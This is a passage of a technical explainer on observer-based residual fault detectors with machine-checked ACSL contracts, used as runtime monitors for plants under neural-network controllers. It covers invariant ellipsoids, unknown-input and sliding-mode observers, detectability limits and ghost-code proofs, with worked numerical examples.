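# Residual fault detectors with machine-checked contracts as runtime monitors for learned controllers

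## The control loop, its faults and the two questions a monitor can ask

A residual fault detector is a program that runs a mathematical model of a machine beside the machine itself and raises an alarm when the two disagree by more than a set amount. Control engineers have designed such detectors for decades, mostly for machines whose failure is dangerous or expensive. But the detector is itself software, and it drifts from its design as people retune parameters by trial and error and merge the code into larger programs, until no mathematical argument covers the code that runs. To address this, Esna Ashari and Feron (2018), in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, took three detectors for a laboratory helicopter and wrote the mathematical properties of each into the source code, as annotations that a verification tool can read and check.

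That helicopter flew under a conventional controller. Many newer machines take their control inputs from a trained neural network, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that such networks are often too complex for anyone to prove safe directly. One response is to add a runtime monitor, which *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) defines as a lightweight software module that runs in parallel with the controlled system and issues a warning when it detects a violation of a specified property. A residual detector fits this definition. The question is how much of the detector's proof still holds when a neural network replaces the conventional controller: which assumptions fail, what an extra check on the network's actions can restore, and what anyone can still certify when the model of the machine is only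 approximate or comes from data.

### One turn of the loop

Engineers call the machine under control the plant. A digital controller runs in a loop, usually many times per second. In each cycle, sensors measure part of what the plant is doing, the controller computes an input from the measurement, and the actuators (motors, valves, brakes) apply that input. The plant moves, and the next cycle starts with a new measurement.

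The laboratory helicopter is an arm with two propellers. Its sensors report three angles, and its controller sends commands to two motors. The manufacturer supplies the controller, a linear formula that multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. A neural policy, which is a trained network that maps measurements to control inputs, replaces that formula. The network can be small. The one in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) has 769 adjustable parameters. It takes four numbers that describe the state, passes them through a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and returns the control input as one number. The rest of the loop stays the same, because the plant responds to the input it receives regardless of how that input was computed.

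### A model of the plant, and what a fault does to it

The standard simple model of a plant has two lines:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here k counts the turns of the loop. The state x(k) is a list of numbers that captures everything about the plant's present condition that affects its future, u(k) is the input and y(k) is the measurement. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B how the input affects it, and C which parts of it the sensors measure. For the helicopter, x holds six numbers (the three angles and their rates of change), u holds two, and y holds three because C selects only the angles. Esna Ashari and Feron write their model in continuous time, with differential equations. A digital controller acts in steps, so engineers commonly convert such a model to discrete time by solving the equations over one controller period.

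The model is an approximation even when the machine is new. The helicopter's true equations are highly nonlinear, and the manufacturer's linear version holds only near the normal operating point.

A fault is an unwanted change in the plant, its actuators or its sensors. A convenient way to write one down is as an extra input that nobody commanded:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E f(k)

with f(k) equal to zero while the machine is healthy and E a matrix that says where the fault enters. This covers more than literal pushes. In one experiment Esna Ashari and Feron weakened the helicopter's two control commands partway through a flight, one to 95 per cent of its commanded value and the other to 30 per cent. The plant then received X u in place of u, where X is the matrix with 0.95 and 0.3 on its diagonal. In the equation this looks just like an additional unknown input of size B(X − I)u, where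 I is the identity matrix. Model mismatch is the wider term: the difference between what the plant does in one step and what the model predicts, whatever the cause. A failing motor produces it, and so does a gust of wind, or a wrong number in A.

### Stability and invariant sets

Take a plant with a single number for its state:

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + 0.5 u(k)

With the input at zero, the state halves at every step (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) and tends to zero, so the system is stable. If the first 0.5 in the equation were 2, the state would double at every step. For a matrix A, the state tends to zero exactly when all the eigenvalues of A are smaller than one in absolute value. A controller can also stabilise a plant that is not stable on its own. The linear helicopter model, for example, keeps drifting after a nudge, and only feedback from the controller brings it back.

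If the input varies but stays between −1 and 1, and the state starts in that range too, the next state can be at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 in size. It therefore stays in the range, and the same argument applies to every later step. The interval from −1 to 1 is called an invariant set, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside, given stated bounds on the inputs. For systems with several state variables, engineers usually use ellipsoids instead of intervals.

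This one line of arithmetic proves a statement about all future steps, for every input sequence within the bound, including any that a neural network might produce. The statement depends entirely on the bound, since an input of 2 takes the state from 1 to 1.5 in a single step.

Invariance also separates a safe state from one that merely looks safe at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it satisfies the safety requirement, but no controller can prevent the crash. If a car approaches the wall from a distance d at speed v, and its brakes provide at most one unit of deceleration, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. It can therefore stop in time if v² ≤ 2d, which makes 4 the highest safe speed at a distance of 8 units. The car stays in the set of states where v² ≤ 2d only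 if its controller brakes in time, so invariance here is a property of the plant and the controller together.

### Contracts

A contract attaches two conditions to a piece of code. If the precondition holds before the code runs, the postcondition holds after. Esna Ashari and Feron illustrate this with about the smallest program possible, shown here in the annotation language for C that they use:

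```
/*@ requires x <= 1;  ensures x <= 2; */
x = 2*x;
```

A deductive verifier turns the code and its contract into a logical formula and has a theorem prover check it. *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for WP, a tool within the C analysis platform Frama-C. WP works backwards from the postcondition, x ≤ 2, and replaces x with the value the assignment gives it, which yields 2x ≤ 2. This is the weakest precondition, the least that must be true beforehand for the postcondition to hold afterwards. The stated precondition must imply it, so the prover receives the formula "if x ≤ 1 then 2x ≤ 2". If the prover succeeds, the contract holds for every execution, which no number of test runs could establish. With a postcondition of x ≤ 1.5, the proof would fail, because x = 1 meets the precondition but ends up at 2.

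By default, WP assumes that the code never causes a runtime error, and someone has to show that separately. The assumption can fail even in a program this short. If x is a machine integer, the condition x ≤ 1 allows negative values so low that doubling them overflows.

Control software runs in an endless loop, so it never reaches a point where a postcondition could be checked. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a property that every pass through the loop preserves. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) sets out three things to prove: the property holds at the start, a pass that begins with it also ends with it, and it implies the designer's safety condition. Esna Ashari and Feron use the one-dimensional plant from above. The loop body is x = 0.5*x + 0.5*u, the property is x*x <= 1, and the proof that a pass preserves it is the same arithmetic that showed the interval to be invariant.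 Because the control engineer's invariant set serves as the programmer's loop invariant, a verifier with no built-in knowledge of helicopters can check a theorem about one.

Their annotation marks the bound on u as an external assumption, which nothing in the code enforces. The proof covers all signals within the stated limits and none outside them. The paper calls these signals "a set of bounded data", but this does not mean a finite dataset.

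### Is the model right, and is the action safe?

A monitor can check two different things: whether the controlled machine still behaves as its model predicts, and whether the controller's proposed action is safe, assuming the model is correct.

Mitsch and Platzer illustrate both with a water tank. The level is x and must never exceed m. The controller sets a net flow f of at most one litre per second in or out, and runs again within ε seconds. In the model, the level after t seconds is x + f t. An action is safe if f ≤ (m − x)/ε, because the tank then cannot overflow before the controller runs again.

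Put some numbers in. Let the tank hold 10 litres, let it contain 9, and let ε be 2 seconds, so that the largest safe inflow is 0.5. If the policy proposes 0.8, the level could reach 10.6, and a check on the action rejects the proposal before any water moves. If the policy proposes 0.4, the check accepts it. Two seconds later the model predicts a level of 9.8. Suppose the sensor reads 9.2. Perhaps the tank leaks, perhaps a valve is stuck, perhaps the sensor is wrong, but the plant and the model have parted ways, and examining the proposed flow could not have revealed it. (A real check needs some slack around 9.8, since the model ignores minor physical effects.)

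The two checks also need different information. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) writes the controller monitor as a function of a state and an action, and the model monitor as a function of a state, an action and the next state. The model monitor can therefore return a result only after the plant has moved. Mitsch and Platzer warn that by then the deviation may already have made the system unsafe.

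A residual detector checks the model by comparing the measured output with the output that an observer predicts. An observer is a program that runs the model and corrects its estimate of the state with each measurement. The detector raises an alarm when the difference between the two outputs, called the residual, passes a threshold. A shield sits between the policy and the plant and checks each action, letting it through only if it is safe according to the model.

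Neither can replace the other. If a neural policy accelerates a working car towards a wall, the car responds to every command as the model predicts, so the residual stays near zero until the collision. If a sensible policy proposes braking in a car whose brakes have failed, the shield accepts because braking is safe according to the model, but the car doesn't slow down. Every proof about safe actions depends on the plant matching its model, and Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" when it doesn't.

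### Three meanings of "neural"

People describe a monitored system as neural in at least three situations, and a residual detector is worth something different in each.

The simplest case is a network that drives a plant with known equations. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studies a car on a single-lane highway, where a network chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. The network is opaque, but the car's motion follows elementary mechanics, in which speed is the rate of change of position and acceleration is the rate of change of speed. A detector can run those equations without any information about the network.

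In other systems, the model of the plant is learned. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a learned Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the probabilities of moving between them. Fulton and Platzer use data from earlier runs to build a set of candidate differential equations and discard a candidate when the observed motion contradicts it. An alarm is harder to interpret in these systems, because the disagreement may come from a broken machine or from a model that was never accurate in that region.

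Finally, a monitor can check the network itself, for example by deciding whether a vision network's report of a pedestrian is believable. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want such a component to state its uncertainty and to report "unknown" when the conditions it relies on fail. No matrices A, B and C predict the correct label, so there is no prediction to subtract from the output, and the residual method doesn't carry over directly.

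### Why good training results do not settle the matter

Good training scores show that a network handles the situations it met in training, but a safety guarantee must cover every state the system can reach. Prebet and colleagues trained a network in the simulator that their case study prescribed, then searched for states from which a crash was still avoidable but the network chose an unsafe action. A successful proof would have ruled out collisions for trips of any length. The search instead led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment and 3,593 in a variant with braking. For a second network, which they describe as an improved version, the figures were 4,852 and 8,713. Because a tool searched for these situations, the figures don't measure how often the car would crash in ordinary driving, but they do show that a policy can still have thousands of dangerous states after it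 has completed its training.

In the simulator configuration that came with the case study, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by one notch, and a second controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, braking lowered the target to 15 and the car still sped up. Under the written specification, braking always slows a moving car, so a proof based on it did not apply to the car in the simulator.

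## How an observer produces a fault signal

An observer running the written specification alongside the car in that simulator would have predicted a falling speed after the "brake" command, while the sensors measured a rising one. The difference between the predicted and measured speeds is the residual. It is almost never zero, even on a healthy machine, so a detector needs a bound on how large it can grow when nothing is wrong. That bound comes from an equation for the observer's error.

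### The error equation

The observer keeps its own estimate of the state, written x̂ (the hat marks an estimate), and updates it once per cycle:

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

The first line computes the residual. In the second line, the first two terms copy the plant's model, and the third corrects the estimate in proportion to the residual. The gain matrix L, which is all the designer has to choose, sets how heavily the observer weights the sensor readings relative to its own prediction.

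Let e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k) be the error of the estimate. Since y = C x, the residual is r(k) = C e(k), the part of the error that the sensors can see. Subtracting the observer's update from the plant's, x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E f(k), gives

e(k+1) = A e(k) + B u(k) − B u(k) + E f(k) − L C e(k)

and therefore

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k) + E f(k).

*Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (Wang, Esna Ashari and colleagues, 2013) uses this equation for the helicopter's detector. The known input u cancels in the subtraction because the plant and the observer both receive it. Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, notes that a designer can always remove the effect of the control input from the residual. This requires that B is correct and that the observer gets the same command as the plant. Removing the effect matters a good deal once a neural network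 chooses that command.

With no fault, the error is multiplied by A − LC at every step. If that matrix passes the eigenvalue test for stability, the error decays to zero from any starting point. This holds even if the plant is unstable. The helicopter drifts without feedback, and a copy of its model run without the correction term would drift away from it, but the correction term keeps the estimate close.

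### A threshold with no false alarms

Real plants also feel disturbances such as wind and friction. Take a plant with one state, a disturbance w that never exceeds 0.1 in size, and a sensor that reads the state directly:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) + w(k) + f(k), y(k) = x(k)

With a gain of 0.5, the error obeys

e(k+1) = 0.4 e(k) + w(k) + f(k)

and the residual equals the error.

Suppose there is no fault and the error is at most 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 in magnitude. The next error is then at most 0.4 × 0.167 + 0.1, which is again 0.167. The interval from −0.167 to 0.167 is therefore an invariant set for the error. If the error starts inside this interval, it stays there until a fault occurs, so a detector with its threshold at 0.167 never raises a false alarm. Here the observer can meet the starting condition by taking the first measurement as its first estimate. *A Novel Observer-Centric Approach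 for Detecting Faults in Islanded AC Microgrids* (2022) uses the same idea for electrical inverters, setting the threshold to the largest residual that disturbances alone can cause.

The price is that small faults can hide. Let f be a constant 0.15. If w happens to be zero, the error climbs towards 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 and the alarm goes off. If w sits at −0.1, the error only reaches 0.05/0.6 = 0.083 and nothing happens. For an alarm to be certain, the fault has to beat the worst disturbance and still cross the threshold:

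(f − 0.1)/0.6 > 0.1/0.6, that is, f > 0.2.

A constant fault is certain to trigger the alarm only if it is more than twice the largest disturbance. A shorter fault must be larger to guarantee an alarm. For example, a fault that lasts a single step may occur when the error is −0.167 and the disturbance is −0.1, and it must then exceed 0.333 to trigger the alarm.

A different gain would not lower the 0.2. With a gain of 0.9, the error equation becomes e(k+1) = w(k) + f(k) and the threshold drops to 0.1, but the effect of the fault shrinks in the same proportion. The higher gain does make the observer respond faster, because old errors no longer carry over to the next step. However, the gain also feeds sensor noise into the estimate. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.05, the threshold at a gain of 0.5 has to rise to 0.258.

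Varga (2019) generalizes this calculation in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. He divides the smallest effect that a fault of unit size has on the residual by the largest effect that noise of unit size has, and calls the ratio the fault-to-noise gap. He then divides the noise bound by this gap to get the minimum size of a detectable fault. In the scalar example, f and w enter at the same place, so the gap is 1 and the minimum is 0.1. A fault of this size can move the residual as far as noise can, but it must be twice as large to guarantee detection, because noise can also act in the opposite direction to the fault.

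*Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) states that, for detectors with bounded disturbances, a measurement outside the predicted set implies a fault, while a measurement inside it indicates nothing either way. In the scalar example, however, the absence of an alarm does limit the sum of the disturbance and the fault. Rearranging the error equation gives w + f = e(k+1) − 0.4 e(k). If neither error crossed the threshold, the machine may still be faulty, but the magnitude of that sum during the step was at most 0.167 + 0.067 = 0.233.

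### When the disturbance has no hard limit

All of this depends on the noise bound of 0.1, and for many machines nobody knows such a bound. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) drops the assumption of bounded noise as unrealistic for road traffic and sets thresholds from the noise statistics instead. If the healthy residual follows a normal distribution, the designer picks a multiple of its standard deviation. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) lists the usual options as two standard deviations, which gives false alarms 4.6 per cent of the time, and three, which gives them 0.3 per cent of the time. In a loop that runs 100 times per second, even the 0.3 per cent rate produces a false alarm every three or four seconds on average.

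The complementary figures, 95.4 and 99.7 per cent, are the probabilities that a healthy residual stays below the threshold, although the survey labels them detection probabilities. The probability of detecting a fault depends on the size of the fault as well as the threshold.

Random noise averages out over time and a persistent fault does not, so a detector that uses the recent history of the residual can find faults that no single reading would reveal. Averaging does not help against a worst-case disturbance, which may stay at −0.1 indefinitely.

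A designer may prioritize limiting false alarms. Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, which compares two observer designs on a simulated farm of seven floating wind turbines. They deliberately used a simple model of the aerodynamics, set out to limit false alarms, and then assessed how sensitive to faults a detector with that model could still be.

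A detector with a low false alarm rate can still miss a fault most of the time. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) shows this on a simulated process with three water tanks. One detector had a false alarm rate of 0.27 per cent but flagged a particular fault only 3.52 per cent of the time. Another, designed with advance information about that fault, had a false alarm rate of 0.37 per cent and flagged it 99.10 per cent of the time. However, favouring the known fault too heavily in the design makes the detector less sensitive to unknown faults.

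### Telling faults apart

The basic observer, which Esna Ashari and Feron call the output observer, reacts to every unknown input. Its alarm says little about what broke. Suppose that the engineer wants to detect one fault, f, and ignore another unknown input, d:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E_f f(k) + E_d d(k)

An unknown input observer does this. As *On the equivalence of model-based and data-driven approaches* (2023) defines it, its error tends to zero from any starting point, whatever d does. The trick is to use the newest measurement, which already contains the effect of the latest d. The observer keeps an internal variable z and adds a share of the measurement to it:

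z(k+1) = F z(k) + T B u(k) + K y(k)

x̂(k) = z(k) + H y(k)

Set T = I − HC, and choose F and K so that the terms in the state cancel, as the input did before. What remains is

e(k+1) = F e(k) + T E_f f(k) + T E_d d(k).

The designer picks H so that T E_d = 0, which removes d, however large it is. The fault f stays visible as long as T E_f is not zero.

Such an H exists only if

rank(C E_d) = rank(E_d).

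The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can produce, so the rank condition means that every independent way d can push the state must cause an independent change in the measurement. *Data-Driven Observers Design for Descriptor Systems* (2026) calls this the observer matching condition. A plant therefore needs at least as many sensors as it has independent inputs for the observer to ignore. The second condition is that the remaining error must be able to die away.

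*A Review of the Unknown Input Observer with Examples* (Nazari, 2015) works through a plant with three states, where the unknown input acts on the first state and sensors read the first and third. T is diagonal with entries 0, 1 and 1, so the observer reads the first state from its sensor and uses the model only for the other two. Without that sensor, C E_d would be zero and no such observer would exist.

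Mechanical systems fail this condition in continuous time if only positions are measured, because a force affects position only through speed, which makes C E_d zero. Nazari's example of two masses joined by springs starts with sensors for the two positions, but the calculation uses sensors for all four states and would fail with only the position sensors. Converting a position-only model to discrete time doesn't solve the problem. For a single mass under an unknown force that stays constant within each step, the rank condition then holds, but the error in the estimated speed changes sign at every step and never shrinks.

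The helicopter has the same difficulty because its motors act on the angles' rates of change, while its sensors measure only the angles. An unknown input observer for the helicopter has to model the ignored fault as a direct change to an angle, and the cancellation is only as accurate as that simplification.

To tell several faults apart, an engineer builds a bank of these observers, each insensitive to a different set of faults. The pattern of alarms then identifies the fault. The most demanding arrangement gives every fault its own alarm, even when several occur at once. According to Varga, this generally takes at least as many measurements as faults and disturbances combined.

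### Estimating the size of a fault

A sliding-mode observer also estimates how large the fault is. Its correction term opposes the output error with nearly its full strength, ρ, almost regardless of the error's size. This drives the error to zero in finite time and holds it there. Holding the error at zero requires the correction to balance the fault exactly, so the designer can estimate the fault from the correction.

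A continuous-time example with one state shows the mechanism. Let the error change at the rate

f − ρ e/(|e| + σ)

where σ is a small number that smooths the switch between pushing up and pushing down. With ρ = 1, σ = 0.01 and a fault of 0.3, the error settles at 0.0043. An ordinary detector would see almost nothing there. The correction at that point is 0.0043/0.0143 = 0.3, which is the fault. If the fault were 1.2, the correction could not exceed 1, the error would run away, and the estimate would be wrong.

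ρ has to exceed the largest possible fault, and Esna Ashari and Feron report that it is hard to tune in practice. If ρ is chosen badly, the signal may still separate the faults but no longer shows their true magnitude. Their method also requires fewer faults than measured outputs, and they knew of no discrete-time version, although digital computers work in discrete steps. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) finds that extra demands also arise for a family of detectors that does not use sliding modes. Requiring the residual to equal the size of the fault makes the existence condition stricter than it is for detection alone.

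Where the method applies, it gives a physical quantity instead of an alarm. For instance, *Adaptive super-twisting observer for fault reconstruction in electro-hydraulic systems* (2020) uses a related observer to reconstruct the leakage in a hydraulic cylinder from the correction signal.

### Four faults on a laboratory helicopter

Esna Ashari and Feron ran all three observers on the helicopter, which can travel around its base, raise or lower its arm (elevation) and tilt its propeller pair (pitch). The manufacturer's controller flew it throughout. In the first experiment, the helicopter flew normally except during three faults. From 10 to 20 seconds, a horizontal force mainly changed the travel angle but also disturbed the pitch. From 30 to 40 seconds, a small mass on one propeller changed the pitch. From 50 seconds until the end, a heavy mass on the main arm changed the elevation.

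The second experiment was the 30-second flight in which two control commands were weakened after 10 seconds. It used the detectors from the first experiment unchanged. They received the command the controller computed, not the weakened one that reached the plant. If the observer had received the weakened command, both sides of the subtraction would have contained it, and the fault would have cancelled along with the input.

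| Observer | Force, small mass, heavy mass | Weakened actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Output observer | Each of the three residuals picks out one fault, though not cleanly | The second and third residuals change clearly; the change in the third then fades |
| Unknown input observer | Three observers, each reacting to one fault and ignoring the other two | Two of the three residuals settle at new values |
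| Sliding-mode observer | One signal shows the force, the other shows both masses | The first signal reacts mostly during the change; the second shows the fault clearly |

Every method detected every fault, and the unknown input observers were best at separating the first three. The output observer also separated them to some extent, but only after trial and error, and no theorem guarantees that it would separate other faults. Esna Ashari and Feron therefore do not try to verify fault isolation for the output observer.

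The test covered only four faults, each at one size and from one flight condition, and a person could see or feel all of them. Even if the four had been a random sample of everything that can go wrong, a detector that misses half of all faults would catch all four one time in sixteen. The false alarm rate is even harder to judge, because the two experiments contain only 40 seconds of fault-free flight for each method. A false alarm once an hour would be intolerable on many aircraft, but it would almost certainly not show up in 40 seconds. The flights do show that the software runs on a real machine with a nonlinear plant, imperfect sensors and an active controller, and that its residuals respond to physical faults of that size. Esna Ashari and Feron say they turn to proof because tests cannot cover all conditions.

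They also warn that feedback makes faults harder to detect, since the controller works to cancel a fault's effect on the machine. This can mask a fault from a person who watches only the angles. But the controller acts through u, which cancels in the error equation, so for an exact linear model it cannot mask a fault in the residual if the fault's size does not depend on the state or the input.

### Faults that leave no trace

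A residual detector computes its output from the signals u and y. If a faulty machine produces the same u and y as a healthy machine would under some permitted disturbance, no residual detector can distinguish the two.

Varga's guide turns this into a test. Let G_d describe how the disturbances appear in the measurements at every frequency, and let G_f do the same for one fault. The fault is detectable, whatever the disturbances do, only if

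rank [G_d G_f] > rank G_d

which means that the disturbances cannot imitate it on all the sensors at once. The scalar example fails the test. The disturbance and the fault enter through the same door, and there is only one sensor, so a disturbance of unlimited size could imitate any fault. The detector works there solely because somebody promised that w stays below 0.1.

Other faults pass the test, but their effect on the residual fades. Suppose the sensor in the scalar example suddenly reads 1 too high. The residual jumps to 1, then falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.22 as the observer adjusts its estimate to the false reading, and settles at 0.167, right at the threshold. If the plant's coefficient is 1 instead of 0.9, so that the plant does not settle by itself, the residual falls to zero and the detector stops signalling while the sensor is still wrong. If the sensor bias in that plant instead grows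 by 0.05 per step, the residual stays at 0.1 (leaving disturbances aside), below the threshold of 0.2, however large the bias becomes. Varga calls a fault strongly detectable if a persistent fault leaves a persistent residual. The third residual of the helicopter's output observer reacted to the weakened actuators and then recovered, so it lacked this property for that fault.

The most troubling case is a fault that grows while the measurement stays still. Consider a stable plant with two states and a sensor on the first:

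x₁(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) + x₂(k) + f(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.2 x₂(k) − f(k)

If the system starts from rest with a fault of 0.01, the sensor shows 0.01 for a single step. A fault of 0.005 at the next step brings the reading back to zero, and f(k) = −x₂(k) keeps it there from then on. Under that fault the hidden state grows by 20 per cent per step. Forty steps later its magnitude has passed 10, and the sensor still reads zero. A broken part is unlikely to follow this schedule by accident, but someone deliberately interfering with the machine could. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) studies which combinations of states an observer can still recover when a plant has unknown inputs of this kind. The paper's rank condition reduces to the classical one when the observer has to recover every state.

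A fault can also go undetected while the actuator is idle. When the command is zero, a motor that delivers 30 per cent of its command has the same output as a healthy one. Xu and colleagues distinguish passive detection, which only monitors the machine, from active detection, which applies inputs chosen to reveal faults but disturbs the machine's normal work. Active detection helps with faults that scale with the command, but not with the growing fault in the two-state plant. The command u cancels from that plant's error equation, so no choice of u makes the fault easier to detect.

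## How the detector's guarantees are written as contracts and proved

The scalar observer with a threshold of 0.167 never raises a false alarm, because its error cannot leave the interval from −0.167 to 0.167 without a fault. The helicopter's error has six components, so the same argument needs a six-dimensional set, and it has to hold for C code that updates those components line by line. The method is to attach a set to the start of the code, work out how each line changes it, and check that the set at the end of a pass fits inside the one at the start.

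### The one-line loop, proved with squares

The loop x = 0.5x + 0.5u, with x and u both between −1 and 1, already has a proof by interval arithmetic. A second proof uses squares, and it is the one that extends to many variables. For any two numbers,

(0.5x + 0.5u)² = 0.5x² + 0.5u² − 0.25(x − u)²

and the last term can only lower the total. If x² ≤ 1 and u² ≤ 1, the square of the new x is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. So a pass that starts with x*x <= 1 also ends with it, and by induction every pass does. There is no slack in this, since x = u = 1 leaves the state at exactly 1.

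The square serves as a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from rest that shrinks under the system's own dynamics. For several variables the usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric positive definite matrix, meaning that V is positive everywhere except at zero. The points where V is at most 1 form an ellipsoid, and P sets its proportions and orientation. In *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software*, Alegre, Feron and Pande (2009) explain that this shape suits control code because a linear system that settles to zero on its own always has an invariant ellipsoid. It may not have an invariant box, which bounds each variable by a separate interval.

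To find P for a system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with uᵀu ≤ 1, the engineer looks for a P and a number α between 0 and 1 such that, for every x and u,

(Ax + Bu)ᵀ P (Ax + Bu) ≤ (1 − α) xᵀPx + α uᵀu

If xᵀPx ≤ 1 before the update, the right side is at most (1 − α) + α = 1, so the new state is still in the ellipsoid. The one-line loop is the case P = 1, α = 0.5. With all terms moved to one side, the condition requires a certain matrix to have no positive eigenvalue. For a fixed α, that matrix depends linearly on P, so the condition is called a linear matrix inequality, and standard numerical solvers can search for P. Wang and colleagues use an inequality of this form for the helicopter's detector.

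### Two ellipsoids for the error

A detector needs sets for the error e = x − x̂. Esna Ashari and Feron define two of them with the same P:

eᵀPe ≤ ζ (nominal) and eᵀPe ≤ ζ̄ (faulty)

The nominal ellipsoid is meant to contain the error as long as any fault is too small to warrant an alarm. The faulty ellipsoid is larger and contains the error for every fault up to an assumed maximum size. In the scalar example, the nominal set is e² ≤ 0.028, the same interval as before, |e| ≤ 0.167. If faults can reach 0.3, the disturbance and fault together can reach 0.4. The error can then reach 0.4/0.6 = 0.667, so the faulty set is e² ≤ 0.444.

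For the helicopter, the calculation starts from the threshold, r_th. One matrix inequality shows that the residual is at most 0.0086 times the size of the fault, so a fault smaller than about 116 r_th cannot reach the threshold. A second shows that, for faults within that limit, the square root of eᵀPe stays below 3.0783 r_th. Squaring gives

ζ = 9.4761 r_th²

which is 0.379 for a threshold of 0.2. For the faulty ellipsoid, Esna Ashari and Feron assume faults up to three times larger. The error equation is linear, so the error can be three times larger too, its square nine times larger, and ζ̄ is 3.411.

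### Carrying an ellipsoid through the code

The annotations are in ACSL, the contract language for C that Frama-C processes. It is still under maintenance: its manual, by Baudin, Cuoq and colleagues (2026), *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language*, has reached version 1.24. ACSL has no built-in notion of an ellipsoid, so Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues (2013), in *From Design to Implementation*, added a library of matrices and vectors and a predicate for membership. With it, a contract for the one-line loop looks like this:

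```
/*@ requires in_ellipsoidQ(Q_1, vect_of_2_scalar(x, u));
    ensures  in_ellipsoidQ(Q_2, vect_of_1_scalar(x)); */
x = 0.5*x + 0.5*u;
```

The library describes an ellipsoid by Q, the inverse of P, because Q can also represent completely flat ellipsoids, for which P does not exist. These sets arise because program variables are often exact copies or multiples of one another. After y = 2*x, for example, the pair (x, y) lies on a line segment, which is a completely flat ellipse.

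The proofs rely almost entirely on two rules. First, if x lies in the ellipsoid with matrix Q and the code multiplies x by A, the new x lies in the ellipsoid with matrix AQAᵀ. The second rule applies when a line of code combines variables from two ellipsoids. If x lies in the ellipsoid with matrix Q₁ and u lies in the one with matrix Q₂, the combined vector (x, u) lies in the ellipsoid whose block-diagonal matrix has blocks Q₁/μ and Q₂/(1 − μ), for any weight μ between 0 and 1.

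In the loop, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1. With μ = 0.5, the merged matrix has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, and the assignment turns it into 0.5² × 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 1. This matches the starting set, so the bound holds on every pass. With μ = 0.8, the result is 0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2 = 1.56, which only shows that |x| is below 1.25. That is true but doesn't complete the proof, because the next pass has to start from 1. Solving the matrix inequality gives both P and the right μ. A general-purpose program analyser would have to guess both, which is the main reason for using control theory in the verification.

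### A plant that exists only in the annotations

The detector's program stores the estimate x̂ but not the true state x, so a contract about the error e = x − x̂ needs a variable that the program doesn't have. ACSL lets you declare that variable in ghost code, which is written inside the annotations. The verifier treats ghost code as ordinary code, and the compiler ignores it. Ghost code may not change any of the program's real variables.

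Wang and colleagues add two ghost plants to the helicopter's software, one healthy and one with weakened actuators. Each receives the command u that the controller computes and updates its own six-number state. A further ghost variable holds the error. The contracts then come in two versions, which ACSL calls behaviours. The nominal behaviour starts from the assumption that the plant state entering the program equals the state of the healthy ghost plant, and it uses the nominal ellipsoids. The faulty behaviour makes the matching assumption about the other plant and uses the larger ones. If the real helicopter resembles neither ghost, neither contract applies. (In the printed listing, both update calls are given the same state variable, one with "faulty" in its name. Taken literally, the healthy ghost plant would never move. It is probably a typing slip, but a slip in ghost code changes the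 theorem, and no flight test would reveal it.)

Ghost variables can also express properties that no sensor could check. Esna Ashari and Feron define a quantity θ as the part of the error's motion that is not due to the observer's own dynamics. In discrete time it is e(k+1) − (A − LC)e(k), which equals E f(k), the effect of the fault. To express isolation for the unknown input observer, they take such a θ, remove the direction in which the fault of interest acts, and require the remainder to be smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. The remainder would be zero in exact arithmetic, and the tolerance allows for numerical errors of about 10⁻¹⁵.

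The way Wang and colleagues obtain the ellipsoid for e has a cost. They supply one ellipsoid for x and one for x̂, and the code generator computes a third for the difference. They do this because the estimate needs a bound of its own, and the generator cannot derive one from the update rule written in terms of e,

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + LC e(k)

since the helicopter's A is not stable. But the rule for the difference treats x and x̂ as if they moved independently, when the whole purpose of an observer is to make them move together. If each ranges from −1 to 1, the rule allows an error of 2, even for an observer whose true error never exceeds 0.01. To rule out false alarms with this ellipsoid alone, the threshold would have to be larger than the entire range over which the proof lets the angles move, and a detector with such a threshold would miss almost everything. Subtracting the other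 way round would avoid the problem: prove a tight ellipsoid for e from the error equation, then bound x̂ as x − e.

### From block diagram to proof

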